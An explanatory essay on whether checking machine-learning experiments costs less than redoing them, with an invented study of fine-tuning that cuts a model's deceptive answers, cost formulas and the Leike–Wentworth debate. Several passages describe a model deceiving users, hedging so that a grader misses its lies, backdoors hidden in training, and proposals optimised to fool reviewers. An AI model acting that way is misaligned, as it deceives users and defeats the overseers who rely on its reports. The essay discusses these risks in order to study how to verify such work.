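# Is checking an experiment faster than redoing it?

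## What does it mean to check an experiment rather than redo it?

In a machine-learning experiment, a researcher tests a claim about a model, which is a computer program that learns from data. The researcher trains a model or takes one that somebody else has trained, changes something about it, measures how it behaves afterwards, and reports the difference. *Checking* the experiment means doing any work that goes into deciding whether to believe the report, from reading it to repeating the study. *Redoing* the experiment means carrying out all of it again, including the setup, runs and analysis. Redoing is therefore one way of checking, and it usually takes a lot of work.

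The decision comes up more often now that AI agents, language models that run in a loop with tools such as a code editor, can do experiments with little supervision. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe leaving agents to work for a few weeks on optimisation theory and physical science. The agents produced 45 potential papers and 8 proposals for laboratory programmes. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that one person would need about 160 working days to review them all, assuming three days per item. They suspect that three days is too low. Many researchers still expect to cope, because checking work is usually easier than doing it.

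### An invented example

Suppose a team has a language model that sometimes misleads its users, for example by saying it has tested a piece of code when it has not. The team writes 500 prompts that tempt the model into such answers, and the model answers 20% of them deceptively. The team then *fine-tunes* the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples, in this case conversations in which an assistant admits what it has not done. The fine-tuned model answers 10% of the same prompts deceptively, and its score on a standard test of general ability does not change. The team reports that its method halves deception with no loss of ability.

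The experiment behind that sentence has many parts. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, divides the scientific method into ten steps, and the middle ones fit this case well. The team begins with a *question* and narrows it to a hypothesis that a test could refute, in this case that the fine-tuning method lowers the rate of deceptive answers. It uses two sets of *data*, the conversations the model learns from and the 500 prompts that test it, and probably cleans both before use. The *training code* adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit the examples. The team also chooses *settings*, such as how far each example may move the weights and how many times the program goes through the data.

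Results also depend on the *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seeds generally produce different models. Gundersen notes that even with the seed fixed, a change of hardware, operating system or compiler settings can alter the outcome.

In the *evaluation*, the team gives its prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, collects 1,000 answers, and labels each one as deceptive or honest. With that many answers, the team would probably use another language model, a grader, to label them. In the *analysis*, the team converts the labels into percentages, and in the *write-up* it bases a claim on them. Gundersen separates these last stages into outcome, analysis and interpretation, and his example shows why. In a 2012 study of image recognition,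 the outcome was a set of labels for pictures, the analysis was a table of error rates, and the interpretation was that such programs compete with humans on some visual tasks. Gundersen wrote in 2020 that other researchers had reproduced the low error rates many times but still disputed whether the programs outdid people.

### What a checker would have to believe

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, separates three judgements about a paper: whether it is new, whether it matters, and whether it is valid, meaning that the evidence supports the claims. Only validity is at issue in a check of the deception result. As Ma describes the work, a checker finds the central claims, locates the evidence for each, recovers the assumptions that the authors left unstated, and tests whether the support holds. For the invented team the assumptions make up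 most of the list:

- The runs happened as the report describes them. The 20% and the 10% come from the same prompts, the same grader and the same way of drawing answers from the model.
- The work contains no *silent bug*, a mistake in code, data or analysis that raises no error and leaves plausible numbers. A script that scores blank answers as honest would flatter a model that had started returning blanks. Code that an AI system writes can also run without complaint while implementing the wrong algorithm, as Kong and colleagues point out.
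- Luck does not explain the gap.
- The honest conversations caused the drop. Perhaps any further training would have done it, even on cookery recipes. An *ablation*, a run in which the researcher removes or changes one component, would show whether that is so.
- The grader's labels follow actual deception. The labelled rate is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the property of interest.
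- None of the 500 prompts slipped into the training data, and they resemble situations that matter outside the test. If the team had trained the deception into its model on purpose, in order to study it, the model would be a *model organism*, and a reader would also have to believe that the method works on deception that arose without anyone's help.
- Ability really did not fall. "No loss" is a *null result*, a finding that no effect, ability or behaviour was there to detect, and a weak test can produce one. The usual safeguard is a *positive control*, a case where the effect is certainly present: the team could damage a copy of the model deliberately and see whether the ability test picks up the damage. Had the team gone further and claimed that its model could no longer deceive at all, readers would also ask about *elicitation*, the effort spent on bringing out what a model can do before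 concluding that it cannot do it.
- The team reported all its attempts. If it tried nine methods and wrote up the best, the 10% is partly a product of selection. Such facts belong to the *project context*, what the people who ran a project know about it and left out of both report and code.

A reader can calculate by hand whether the choice of prompts is likely to explain the drop. Rates of 20% and 10% on 500 prompts correspond to 100 and 50 deceptive answers. If the prompts are a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)/500, or about 2.2 percentage points. The drop of 10 points is then about 4.5 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 5.6 to 14.4 points, so the choice of prompts is an unlikely explanation. This treats the two sets of answers as independent, but the team used the same prompts twice, so the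 true uncertainty is probably smaller. The calculation doesn't cover variation between training seeds, and a single training run can't show how much the 10% would change with another seed.

It also leaves out the grader. Suppose the fine-tuned model has learnt to hedge, and the grader passes hedged lies as honest. If the grader therefore misses half of the deceptive answers, a true deception rate of 20% will be measured as 10%, even if every other item on the list is correct.

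### Levels of check

Checkers have roughly six things they can do about such doubts, here in rising order of typical cost.

| Check | What the checker does | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Follows the argument from the numbers to the claim | Whether the claim would follow if the numbers were right |
| Inspect code and logs | Reads the programs and the records that the runs left behind | Whether the team did what the report describes |
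| *Rerun* | Executes the original code again, with the same or different seeds | Whether the code yields the reported numbers and, with new seeds, how much they vary |
| Run new ablations | Removes or changes one component and runs the rest | Which component causes the effect |
| *Reimplement* | Writes the code again from its description, without using the original | Whether the method as described gives the result, independently of quirks in the original code |
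| Test in a new setting | Tries the claim on other models, prompts or graders | How far the claim extends |

A reimplementation, once the checker has also run the new code and analysed the output, is a redo in all but name.

The share of wrong results that a check detects is its *catch rate*, and a check that takes more work doesn't necessarily have a higher one. For the hedging model, a rerun would return 10% again, and so would a reimplementation that kept the same grader. An ablation would seem to show that the honest conversations reduced deception, when deception had not dropped. Someone who read fifty of the logged answers would have a fair chance of noticing the problem.

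Which of these checks an outsider can do depends on what the team releases. Gundersen distinguishes between releasing text alone, text with code, text with data, and all three together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 runnable systems that automate research. Of these, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. Without the seeds, a checker can still run the code but will get somewhat different numbers and has to judge whether they are close enough.

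Full release makes checking easier, but in Gundersen's account, a repeat with the same code and data supports the claim only for that code and data. He sees little if any value in executing the same program on the same hardware, where "someone else pushes a button". That seems too harsh for reports written by agents, since rerunning the code at least exposes figures that it never produced. He is more convincing when he argues that repeating an experiment increases trust in its result, while only new and different experiments add evidence for the hypothesis. If the fine-tuning method fails on another model, the team may still have been right about its own. According to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), finding out whether such a failure comes from a mistake or from a real difference between the studies takes further time and resources, and is often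 hard.

Scientists call this kind of work *reproducing* or *replicating* a result, but different fields use the two words in contradictory ways. The National Academies define reproducing a result as getting it again from the same data and code, and replicating it as getting a consistent answer to the same question from new data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that puts badges on papers whose results others have confirmed, used the words the other way round until 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced the swap, so a team now reproduces a result with the authors' own materials and replicates it with materials it has developed independently. An older computing paper may therefore use the two words in the opposite way from what a reader today would assume.

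*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, uses a finer scheme. It calls work reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, replicable if the result holds when only the data change, robust if it holds when only the analysis changes, and generalisable if it holds when both change. Reimplementing the invented team's method and testing it on the original 500 prompts would count towards robustness under this scheme, but it fits neither of the National Academies' definitions. The words *rerun* and *reimplementation* avoid this confusion because each describes what the checker did.

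### Three costs

A check takes researcher hours, computing (machine time, or the money that pays for it) and calendar time before an answer arrives. It can need little of one and a lot of another. Suppose that in the invented example, one fine-tuning run keeps one machine busy for ten hours. A rerun then takes the checker perhaps half an hour to start, uses ten machine-hours and is ready the next morning. Five reruns with five new seeds use fifty machine-hours, but on five machines the wait is still ten hours and the checker's effort hardly grows. Checking the grader by hand needs no computing, but at a minute per answer, the 1,000 answers would take one person nearly 17 hours.

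Checking also takes new researcher hours each time. Ma points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it from the prose.

Money can shorten the wait for a result only up to a point. The steps of a single training run happen in sequence, and each extra machine speeds them up by less. Laboratory sciences are more limited still. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind article on how scientists might validate AI-generated ideas, notes that even in an automated laboratory, cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish.

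Producing results also takes computing, calendar time and researcher hours, and agents have changed these unequally. Gusev and Bernal Neira paid 800 dollars a month for subscriptions, and estimated that the computing their agents used in the first four weeks would have cost more than 15,000 dollars at metered prices. They estimated that most of the calendar time went on waiting for usage limits to reset. Their own work consisted of writing prompts, supplying papers, and starting and stopping sessions. Checking their agents' output would take far more researcher hours than producing it did, though a review by human readers would use almost no computing.

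## Is checking easier than doing in principle?

The best-known argument that checking is easier than doing comes from Jan Leike, who in 2022 was working at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) proposed building an AI system that does alignment research, so that people could judge the research instead of producing it. The plan saves effort only if judging takes less work than producing. Leike thinks it does, and he gives examples from many parts of life.

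Football spectators can tell who is winning, although few of them could play in the match. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build either. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working, and if those assessments contained no information, promotions would be random. Leike also says that buyers can't tell what is in a nutritional supplement without laboratory equipment, so poor supplements flood the market.

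Leike's example closest to experiments is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so the reviews carry a real but moderate signal. That signal is about whether a paper looks good enough for NeurIPS, which is all Leike claims. Both committees read the same text, so both would miss a silent bug that the text doesn't reveal.

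Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would be stuck as well, because anyone who solved the problem could not convince the others. A participant in the discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) expected instead that people would accept a proposal too readily, because informal arguments with hidden flaws often persuade them. Both may be right, since people can be easy to convince and also bad at checking.

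Jason Wei, an AI researcher, made a similar case in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) but paid more attention to the exceptions. He starts with tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a crossword, or a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write and a layperson minutes to try out. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or, often, writing a data-processing program that someone else has to check. Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose and years to test.

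Wei is interested in which tasks AI systems can learn by trial and error, a kind of training that needs a quick verdict on every attempt. He lists five conditions for such tasks, and the invented deception experiment, in which fine-tuning cut a model's deceptive answers from 20% to 10%, meets few of them.

| Wei's condition | Sudoku | The deception experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly: people may disagree about which answers are deceptive |
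| A check takes seconds | Yes | No: reading all 1,000 answers takes nearly 17 hours |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Partly: reruns can, but each human reader adds hours |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes | No: another seed gives another number, and a faulty grader repeats its mistakes |
| Solutions are easy to rank | No: a grid is right or wrong | Partly: a lower rate is a better outcome, but not a more trustworthy one |

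Preparation can make checking easier, as Wei points out. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do the same for code. Researchers run experiments to find answers nobody has yet, so they can't prepare an answer key, but they can prepare positive controls.

### Why a Sudoku grid is quick to check

Leike's first example is a formal one from computer science. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence for it that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. The class *P*, which is part of NP, contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some questions are quick to check but slow to answer, but nobody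 has proved it.

In Sudoku, the question is whether a partly filled grid has a valid completion, and the evidence is a completed grid. The checker confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains the digits 1 to 9, which takes 243 cell readings, and then compares the grid with the printed clues. A puzzle with 30 clues has 51 blank cells, which can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but nobody knows a method that stays quick for every puzzle as the grids get larger.

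Factoring is also easier to check than to do. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if a person tries one prime after another, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For very large numbers, finding the primes is practically impossible, while checking them still takes a split second. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that the security of the internet depends on this difference. Like Leike, he concludes that an unreliable AI system is acceptable if its answers are far easier to check than to produce.

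The definition of NP requires a quickly checkable proof only when the answer is yes. A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every puzzle that has no solution. Checking a claim that an experiment found nothing raises a similar difficulty.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this comparison proves much less than people take from it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (Wentworth, 2022), he starts by noting that NP, by definition, contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ therefore gives no reason to expect easy checks for problems outside NP.

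He then offers a problem outside NP. Some computer programs eventually stop, or *halt*, and others run forever. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can decide whether any given program halts.

The proof of that impossibility starts by supposing that some program H always gives the right answer. A programmer could then build another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what a program does, though the newsletter Computer Things explains that a checker can still succeed on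 particular kinds of program, with more effort.

Commenters replied that Wentworth had compared two unlike tasks. One is to write a single program that halts, while the other, which is impossible, is to decide for every possible program whether it halts. Anyone who reads a program that only prints a word can see that it halts, because it contains no loops.

Other replies concerned the evidence available to the checker. Checking in the NP sense means checking a proof that the producer supplies, and the author of a halting program in Wentworth's example supplies none. One commenter suggested a clearer case. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer attaches the two primes, the check is quick. Leike's own exceptions are similar. For example, encrypting a picture of a dog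 is easy, but telling from the encrypted data that the picture contains a dog is very hard.

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, prove that finding true statements about programs is harder, in a precise sense, than checking statements that somebody else has supplied. So checking can be easier than doing outside NP too, but this still depends on what the producer supplies.

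### Sand piles and adversaries

The reply most relevant to delegated research came from a commenter who compared the halting problem to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can make a pile of twelve inches. If the worker delivers one of 6.0000001 inches, the customer would need very precise instruments, and a philosophical account of "tall", to know whether it counts. But the customer can ask for a taller pile without settling the question. Similarly, someone who asked for a halting program and received an inscrutable one can send it back.

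Reviewers of experiments can do this too. If the fine-tuning had reduced deceptive answers only from 20% to 18% on 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 percentage points, and a reviewer could not tell whether the effect was real, however carefully they studied those 500 prompts. But they could ask for 5,000 prompts, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points.

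Wentworth answered that asking again works badly against an adversary, because someone trying to fool the checker will not deliver an obviously borderline result. Leike accepts part of this and gives an example from machine learning. An attacker who controls only the random choices made during training can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A reviewer who doesn't know that this is possible could read the whole training program and miss the flaw. Leike also doubts that checking stays easier when the reviewer doesn't dare run the code, since rewriting it from scratch might take less work than finding what is hidden in it.

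The two sides differ mostly over how many flaws a checker has to catch. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers may miss things, and that if missing an error were punished by death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are wrong, and a check catches 60% of those and never rejects a sound report. It removes 12 reports, and 8 of the 88 that pass, or about 9%, are still wrong. That error rate is probably low enough for choosing which method to study next, but it is too high if one wrong report could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

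Leike separates the two standards in the 2022 discussion. He thinks people are unlikely to be able to tell all the good alignment proposals from the bad, or even to avoid ever accepting a bad one. He is more optimistic that people with AI assistance will be better at judging proposals than at producing them. His reason, given in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), is that confirming a bug somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it. The commenter who argued with Wentworth had looked at entries from the Underhanded C contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once someone showed it to them. Another participant objected that confirming individual flaws never establishes that none remain, which seems right.

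Adversarial pressure doesn't require anybody to intend harm. In the same 2022 discussion, a critic of Leike argued that if developers train a system to produce proposals that reviewers like, they also reward proposals that fool reviewers. A supporter illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, a system that searches for promising ones will almost never find a correct one by luck. The reply was that the same count applies to human authors, who do manage to write good proposals. The argument does seem to wrongly rule out human success too, but the critics answered that human authors know how they reached their conclusions and can trust the process, while a reviewer sees only the finished proposal.

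Selecting the best result has a similar effect in experiments. Suppose a team tries nine fine-tuning methods, none of which does anything, so the true deception rate stays at 20%. Each measurement on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the nine measured rates will be about 17.3% on average. An agent that tries a hundred such methods will get a best result of about 15.5% on average, and a report of that run alone will look like a modest success. The error is easy to correct here, because measuring the winning model again on new prompts will return 20% on average. But a reader would only think to do this if they suspected that there had been a hundred attempts.

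### What carries over to experiments

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), describing ease of checking as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A comment there gives the example of a paper claiming that a protein called FoxO mediates inflammation during a type of skull surgery. A reader can look for clumsily invented data or signs of selective analysis, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is right.

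A finished Sudoku grid contains enough information to check it, so two identical grids are either both right or both wrong. But when two reports of an experiment are identical, one can be right and the other wrong. Suppose two teams publish the same report of the deception experiment, word for word, but one team's script counted blank answers as honest and the other's did not. No reader can tell from the reports which team made the mistake, because the difference is in what happened on the teams' machines.

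In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim assumes that the correctness of a solution depends only on the problem and the solution. Under that assumption, the working that comes with a maths answer adds no information about whether the answer is right, though it can save the checker a lot of computation. The assumption fails for experiments. The checker can learn things from logs, code and model weights that nobody could work out from the report alone, even with unlimited time. Some of this material is better evidence than the rest, since a faulty or dishonest process can also produce faulty or invented logs.

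Some claims in an experiment can be made much easier to check than to produce, as with a Sudoku. If the team releases its fine-tuned model, a checker can run the 500 prompts on it and count the deceptive answers without repeating the ten machine-hours of training. That tests the claim that this particular model has a 10% rate, as far as the grader can be trusted. The released model is not enough to test the claim that the honest conversations caused the drop, which takes an ablation and therefore another round of training.

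One reply to Wentworth showed that for a fixed mathematical question, checking an answer can't be harder than finding one, because the checker can ignore the supplied proof and solve the problem from scratch. This limit is less firm for experiments. Suppose the checker redoes the whole deception study and measures 14% where the team reported 10%. The gap is about two standard errors, so it might come from chance in the answers, the training seed, a bug in the original or a bug in the redo. The checker has already done all the work of a redo and still has to find out which of these caused the gap.

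## At what point does checking save time?

Suppose a researcher gives a task to an AI system, checks the output, and does the task personally if the output isn't good enough. On average, this saves time if the hours spent checking are fewer than the hours of work avoided. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a formula and estimates its terms. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own jobs.

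### OpenAI's time model

The formula describes someone who tries the model once and falls back on their own work if the output fails:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Here w is the chance that the output is good enough. The person always spends the model time and the review time, and with probability 1 − w they also spend the full time that the task takes by hand. Without the model, they would simply spend the human time. Using the model therefore saves time only if the model time and review time together come to less than w × human time, which means

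w > (model time + review time) / human time

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the terms for 220 of the tasks. On average, experts reported taking 404 minutes to do a task, and graders took 109 minutes to review an output. The models needed only a few minutes, so w has to exceed about 109/404, or 27%, for checking to save time. To estimate w, they used the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's output to a human expert's.

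| Model | Win rate | Speed-up if nobody reviews | Speed-up with one try, then doing it by hand | Speed-up if the person retries until the output is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o's speed-up was below 1, which means that using it was slower than working alone. A person would spend about 110 minutes getting and reviewing its output, then seven times out of eight would still have to do the task themselves, which takes 404 minutes. That averages 464 minutes, an hour more than working alone. GPT-5 saved time, but only reduced the average to about 360 minutes.

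Someone who keeps retrying reviews 1/w outputs on average, so they spend (model time + review time)/w. This is less than the human time under the same condition as before, which is why retrying saved time with GPT-5 and lost time with GPT-4o. Patwardhan and colleagues think their estimate understates the savings, because people would improve their prompts and review faster with practice. It could also overstate them, because retrying never saves time on tasks that a model always fails.

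In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Lijo, an independent researcher who wrote the paper with help from the AI model Claude, points out that the 2025 figures assume a person who rejects an output starts again from nothing. If repairs took no time, GPT-5's speed-up would be 3.56x instead of 1.12x. It could not be higher unless the review became faster, because even a perfect model's output would need review.

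Models have improved a lot since those measurements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that graders rated GPT-5.2's output as good as or better than the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Neither announcement gives a new review time or a speed-up that includes review. Patwardhan and colleagues presented a version of their paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, but it has the same table for the same four models. If a review still takes 109 minutes and GPT-5.5 produces its output instantly, the formula gives about 170 minutes per task, a speed-up of 2.4x.

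These results depend heavily on what counts as good enough. GPT-5.2 beat or tied the expert in 70.9% of comparisons but clearly beat the expert in only 49.8%. OpenAI says the model works more than 11 times as fast as an expert, which would mean at most 37 minutes per task. Assuming the old review time, the speed-up is then at least 1.5x if a tie is good enough and at least 1.2x if it isn't. Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts grade GPT-5's losing outputs. These experts rated about 29% of the outputs bad or catastrophic, and their most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's. If people redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, w for GPT-5 would be about 82% instead of 39%, and the speed-up would be about 2.2x.

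### Why these figures do not describe research

GDPval's graders ranked finished work without being told who had made it. They judged style and format as well as correctness. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. They also had a human expert's version of the same task, which works a little like an answer key, and a new experiment has no answer key. In the invented deception study, a report built on a faulty grader could easily look better than a sound report because its numbers would be more impressive.

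Patwardhan and colleagues left tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people out of *GDPval*, and they put the full context of each task into the prompt. Research scientist isn't among the 44 occupations it covers. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Much of what a checker needs to know about an experiment is project context of this kind.

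The formula also adds machine minutes to human minutes. That hardly matters when GPT-5 takes four and a half minutes, but it would distort the total for an experiment that takes days of machine time.

The formula's most serious gap is that it has no term for mistakes in the review. As Lijo notes, it assumes that reviewers always recognise a bad output. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their analysis, which leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

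### Adding the catch rate

In an invented case, redoing an experiment takes a researcher 40 hours and checking it takes 10. Seventy percent of the results are right. The check catches 60% of the wrong ones and raises no false alarms, and the researcher redoes every experiment that fails the check. A redo always comes out right, which is a generous assumption.

Out of 100 results, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The check catches 18 of the wrong ones and misses 12. Checking all 100 takes 1,000 hours and redoing the 18 takes 720, so the average is 17.2 hours per result, less than half the 40 hours each would take to redo. The researcher accepts the other 82 results without redoing them, and 12 of those, or 14.6%, are wrong.

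A perfect check would have caught all 30 wrong results and raised the average to 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 hours. The weaker check is faster because the researcher never redoes the 12 experiments whose errors it missed. Lijo makes the same point about studies of AI and productivity. If researchers measure only the time people spend, skipping the check looks like the best way to save time.

Judged by hours alone, this check would be worthwhile even if every result were wrong. The researcher would spend 10 hours checking each result and redo the 60% that failed the check, for an average of 34 hours per result. That is still faster than redoing everything, but every result that passed the check would be wrong.

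How far accepted results can be trusted also depends on how many of the incoming results were right. If 95% were right, the same check would leave about 2% of the accepted ones wrong, at 11.2 hours each. If only 30% were right, 48% of the accepted ones would be wrong. A checker who doesn't know how often the team or agent makes mistakes can't work out either figure.

If the check also raised false alarms on a tenth of the right results, the researcher would redo seven more experiments in every hundred, and the average time would rise to 20 hours. The share of wrong results among those accepted would also rise, from 14.6% to 16%, because fewer right ones would pass.

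### What an accepted error costs

Whether 14.6% is tolerable depends on how much time an accepted error later wastes. Suppose it wastes L hours, perhaps because the team builds its next experiment on the wrong result. The average time per result is then 0.3 × L hours if the team accepts everything unchecked, 17.2 + 0.12 × L hours if it checks, and 40 hours if it redoes everything. Checking takes the least time only if an error wastes between about 96 and 190 hours. If an error wastes less time than that, accepting everything unchecked is fastest, and if it wastes more, redoing every experiment is.

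A higher catch rate widens this range, even if the check takes no longer:

| Catch rate | Hours per result | Wrong among accepted results | Cost of an accepted error at which checking is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.6 | 23.1% | None |
| 60% | 17.2 | 14.6% | 96 to 190 hours |
| 90% | 20.8 | 4.1% | 77 to 640 hours |
| 100% | 22.0 | 0% | Above 73 hours |

The check with a 30% catch rate takes the least time and is never worth doing. To see why, take an error cost of 133 hours, where accepting everything and redoing everything both cost 40 hours per result. Checking has its best chance here, because a lower error cost favours accepting and a higher one favours redoing. At this point a 10-hour check with catch rate c costs 50 − 28c hours in total, which is below 40 only if c is above 36%. In general, if w is the share of results that are right, a check can be the best choice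 only if

w × catch rate > checking time / redoing time

If the check catches every error, this is the same as OpenAI's break-even condition, except for the model time. If it catches fewer, the work being checked has to be right more often, or the check has to be faster, to make up for the errors it misses.

Lijo calculates a similar limit from an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the answer right. Those who had GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Using GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. A client who acted on bad advice would probably lose more than that.

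### How much trust an extra hour buys

A checker can raise the catch rate by spending longer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the result. More effort raises the chance of detecting an error, but with diminishing returns, and the worker has to redo the task if they detect one. In the model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can abruptly change the best policy, for instance from delegating with checks to delegating without them. The best policy in the invented case also switches, at 96 and 190 hours.

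Lijo uses a curve from the theory of searching for objects, which the US Navy worked on in the 1940s. Under this curve, each equal stretch of checking catches the same share of the remaining errors. If 10 hours catch 60% of the errors, 20 hours catch 84% and 30 hours catch about 94%.

Better AI systems therefore need not lead to fewer accepted errors. Lijo gives the example of a worker who takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, and who loses ten hours to each missed error. If this worker knows how often the AI makes mistakes and checks for as long as is worthwhile, errors get through on about 0.85% of tasks, whether the AI is wrong 5% or 30% of the time. As the AI improves, the worker spends less time checking. The worker stops checking once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, and from then on further improvements reduce the errors that get through.

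A worker who overestimates the AI will check too little, and Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. It checked short financial briefs, some of which contained a planted wrong figure, and could look up the nine figures in company filings, with each lookup counted as three minutes. The true error rate was 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer so, no wrong figure got through. When he told it 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, saving about 21 minutes, but 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. With each missed error counted as ten hours, that added an average of 135 minutes per brief. The test used 40 briefs and a single reviewer model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to people, but people can easily trust a source too much as well.

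The reviewer in Lijo's tests usually looked up either all nine figures or none, and nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error. In experiments, some silent bugs leave no trace in anything the checker can see, so the catch rate may stop rising well short of 100%, however long the check takes. But one well-chosen test sometimes exposes a bug within minutes. Lijo's curve lies between these cases and is only an assumption.

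Applied to the invented case, it gives the time needed to meet different standards. Redoing everything still takes 40 hours per result.

| Largest acceptable share of wrong results among those accepted | Catch rate needed | Hours of checking | Total hours per result, including redos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 59% | 9.7 | 16.7 |
| 5% | 88% | 22.9 | 33.4 |
| 3% | 93% | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| 1% | 98% | 40.9 | 52.6 |

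Checking saves almost 7 hours per experiment if a team can tolerate 5% of its accepted results being wrong. If the team can tolerate only 1%, checking the same experiment with the same checker loses more than 12 hours. The team would then do better to redo every experiment from the start, provided that no more than 1% of the redone results are wrong. Whether checking is faster than redoing therefore depends on the share of wrong results the team will accept.

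## How long has checking research taken in practice?

To use the break-even conditions, a team needs to know how many hours a check takes and how many a redo takes. Hardly anyone has measured both for research. The best evidence comes from one mathematical proof, two agent-run projects that experts graded, a study of code review at a software company, and two randomised trials in which people reran published studies. Checking the proof took longer than the AI models had taken to find it. Where the two can be compared, checking probably still took less time than having people do the research, but that comparison rests mostly on judgement.

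### A proof that took longer to check than to find

AdaBoost is a learning algorithm that combines many weak classification rules into a strong one. In each round it picks the rule that does best on the weighted training examples, then raises the weights of the examples that rule got wrong. In 2012 three researchers asked whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample that joins two small learning problems that compete for the updates. In the long run, one of them wins about 40.26% of the contests. The exact share is an irrational number, but if the weights repeated in a cycle, it would be a ratio of whole numbers.

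Two AI models did most of the technical work in about two weeks and more than 100 queries. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted the proofs, Claude Opus 4.6 criticised them and suggested directions, and Wang chose which directions to follow. Checking the result took over a month. GPT-5.4 Pro helped with this too, and its verification answers took 12.5 of its 64 hours on the project. The models' critiques reduced the number of false claims but missed some errors, so Wang also checked the argument by hand. Wang says the review took so long mainly because the models' presentation of the argument had gaps and ambiguities, and calls the work extremely tedious.

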